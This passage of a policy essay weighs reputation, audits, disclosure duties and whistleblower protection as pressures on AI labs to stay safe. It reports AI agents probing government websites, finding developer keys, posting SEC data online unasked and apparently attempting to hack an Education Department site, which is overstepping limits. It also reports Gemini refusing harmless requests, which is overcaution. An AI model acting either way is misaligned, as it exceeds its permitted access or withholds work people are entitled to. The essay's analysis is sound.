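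The second pause became public on 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that over the summer its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case they found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

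OpenAI later wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that the pause had begun on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. If so, the company paused before the disclosure made headlines, even though the order of these announcements makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. It could still have paused because it expected the headlines.

Transluce, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt, and ChatGPT users had no way to notice it.

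### Restraint or concealment

The argument that reputation makes AI safer depends on companies giving up something valuable. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the release of a new model after its own researchers raised concerns. If concern for its reputation contributed to either decision, that concern helped hold back systems whose dangers most customers could not have judged. A reputation for restraint can also attract users, as when Claude gained them after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute could also cause "significant reputational harm".

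The argument against relying on reputational risk is that a company can protect its name by hiding problems instead of fixing them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

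The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Any company has secrets its staff shouldn't share, and details of a dangerous model may be among them. But whatever OpenAI's motive, the firings could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators. In the earlier example, if the chance of speaking fell from 2% to 1% for each of ten employees, the developer would go back to cheating.

Fear of criticism can also make a product bland. Gemini refused harmless requests after Google tried to keep it from causing offence, and this made nobody safer. A company that fixes a problem to quiet the press can also stop working on it once the coverage ends, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o.

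Each company will also accept only so much restraint. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI argued in a post described on 1 December that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and proposed shared safety checks that developers would have to pass before continuing. Exposure doesn't solve this problem, since a developer can race openly. Shared rules could reduce G, because pausing would no longer let a rival get ahead. OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass.

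### Ways to raise the chance of exposure

The press already does some of this work. In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, developers choose whether to make a safe product, and users can follow a news source that identifies unsafe ones correctly with probability q. If all users follow it, a safe developer sells to a share q of them and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. Safety therefore pays when

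(2q − 1) × b > c

where b is the value of a full market and c the extra cost of safety. This is the earlier rule in another form, with 2q − 1 in place of p. If b is 60 and c is 10, q has to exceed only 58%, so the news source needs to be just somewhat better than a coin toss.

That result depends on everyone paying attention, and in the model users bear a cost to get good information. Once nearly all products are safe, a user does better by trusting them all and avoiding that cost. But when enough users stop checking, unsafe products become profitable again. In simulations, cooperation collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when either information or safety cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a related model in which the media also need a reward for accuracy. In that model, regulators invest less in their own checks when the media investigate developers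 well, so good journalism may partly replace regulation instead of adding to it.

Disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection could make exposure depend less on public attention. The table shows how each would affect the developer with a $10 million gain, a $60 million loss and ten employees who know the secret. The effect sizes are invented.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
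|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each employee has a 1% chance of speaking | 9.6% | $5.7 million | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Each employee's chance rises to 2% | 18.3% | $11.0 million | No |
| Audit | A separate 20% chance of finding the steering | 27.6% | $16.6 million | No |
| Disclosure duty | A further $50 million penalty for a false report | 9.6% | $10.5 million | No, but only just |

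A disclosure duty alone does little to raise p if a company is willing to lie, though it mainly increases what the company stands to lose by lying. It works much better for facts that a company would rather not publish but would report truthfully if required, such as how OpenAI measures trust in ChatGPT and what the scores are. The law on share sales shows both the strength and the weakness of such duties. Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks, including some that few companies would mention in an advertisement, but Mowshowitz found much of the document repetitive and thought it played down the danger.

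Audits can find problems that nobody inside the company has reported, but only in what the auditor can examine. An auditor using test accounts, for example, can't learn why OpenAI chose one version of a model over another. An auditor who depends on the company for access or payment also has a reason to be lenient.

Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest of the three, and it can expose secrets that outsiders wouldn't think to look for. It fails when no single employee sees the whole problem. If fifty small product changes each made a chatbot slightly more likely to encourage shopping, every team could truthfully say that it had done nothing wrong. Employees also have to be able to prove their claims, and a secret contract is easier to prove than a gradual change in tone.

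Klein and Leffler expected legal contracts to work better than reputation when an outsider can easily specify and measure what a company has promised. A promise to label ads fits that description. A slight preference for advertisers in a chatbot's advice is closer to their example of something hard to measure, the taste of a hamburger.
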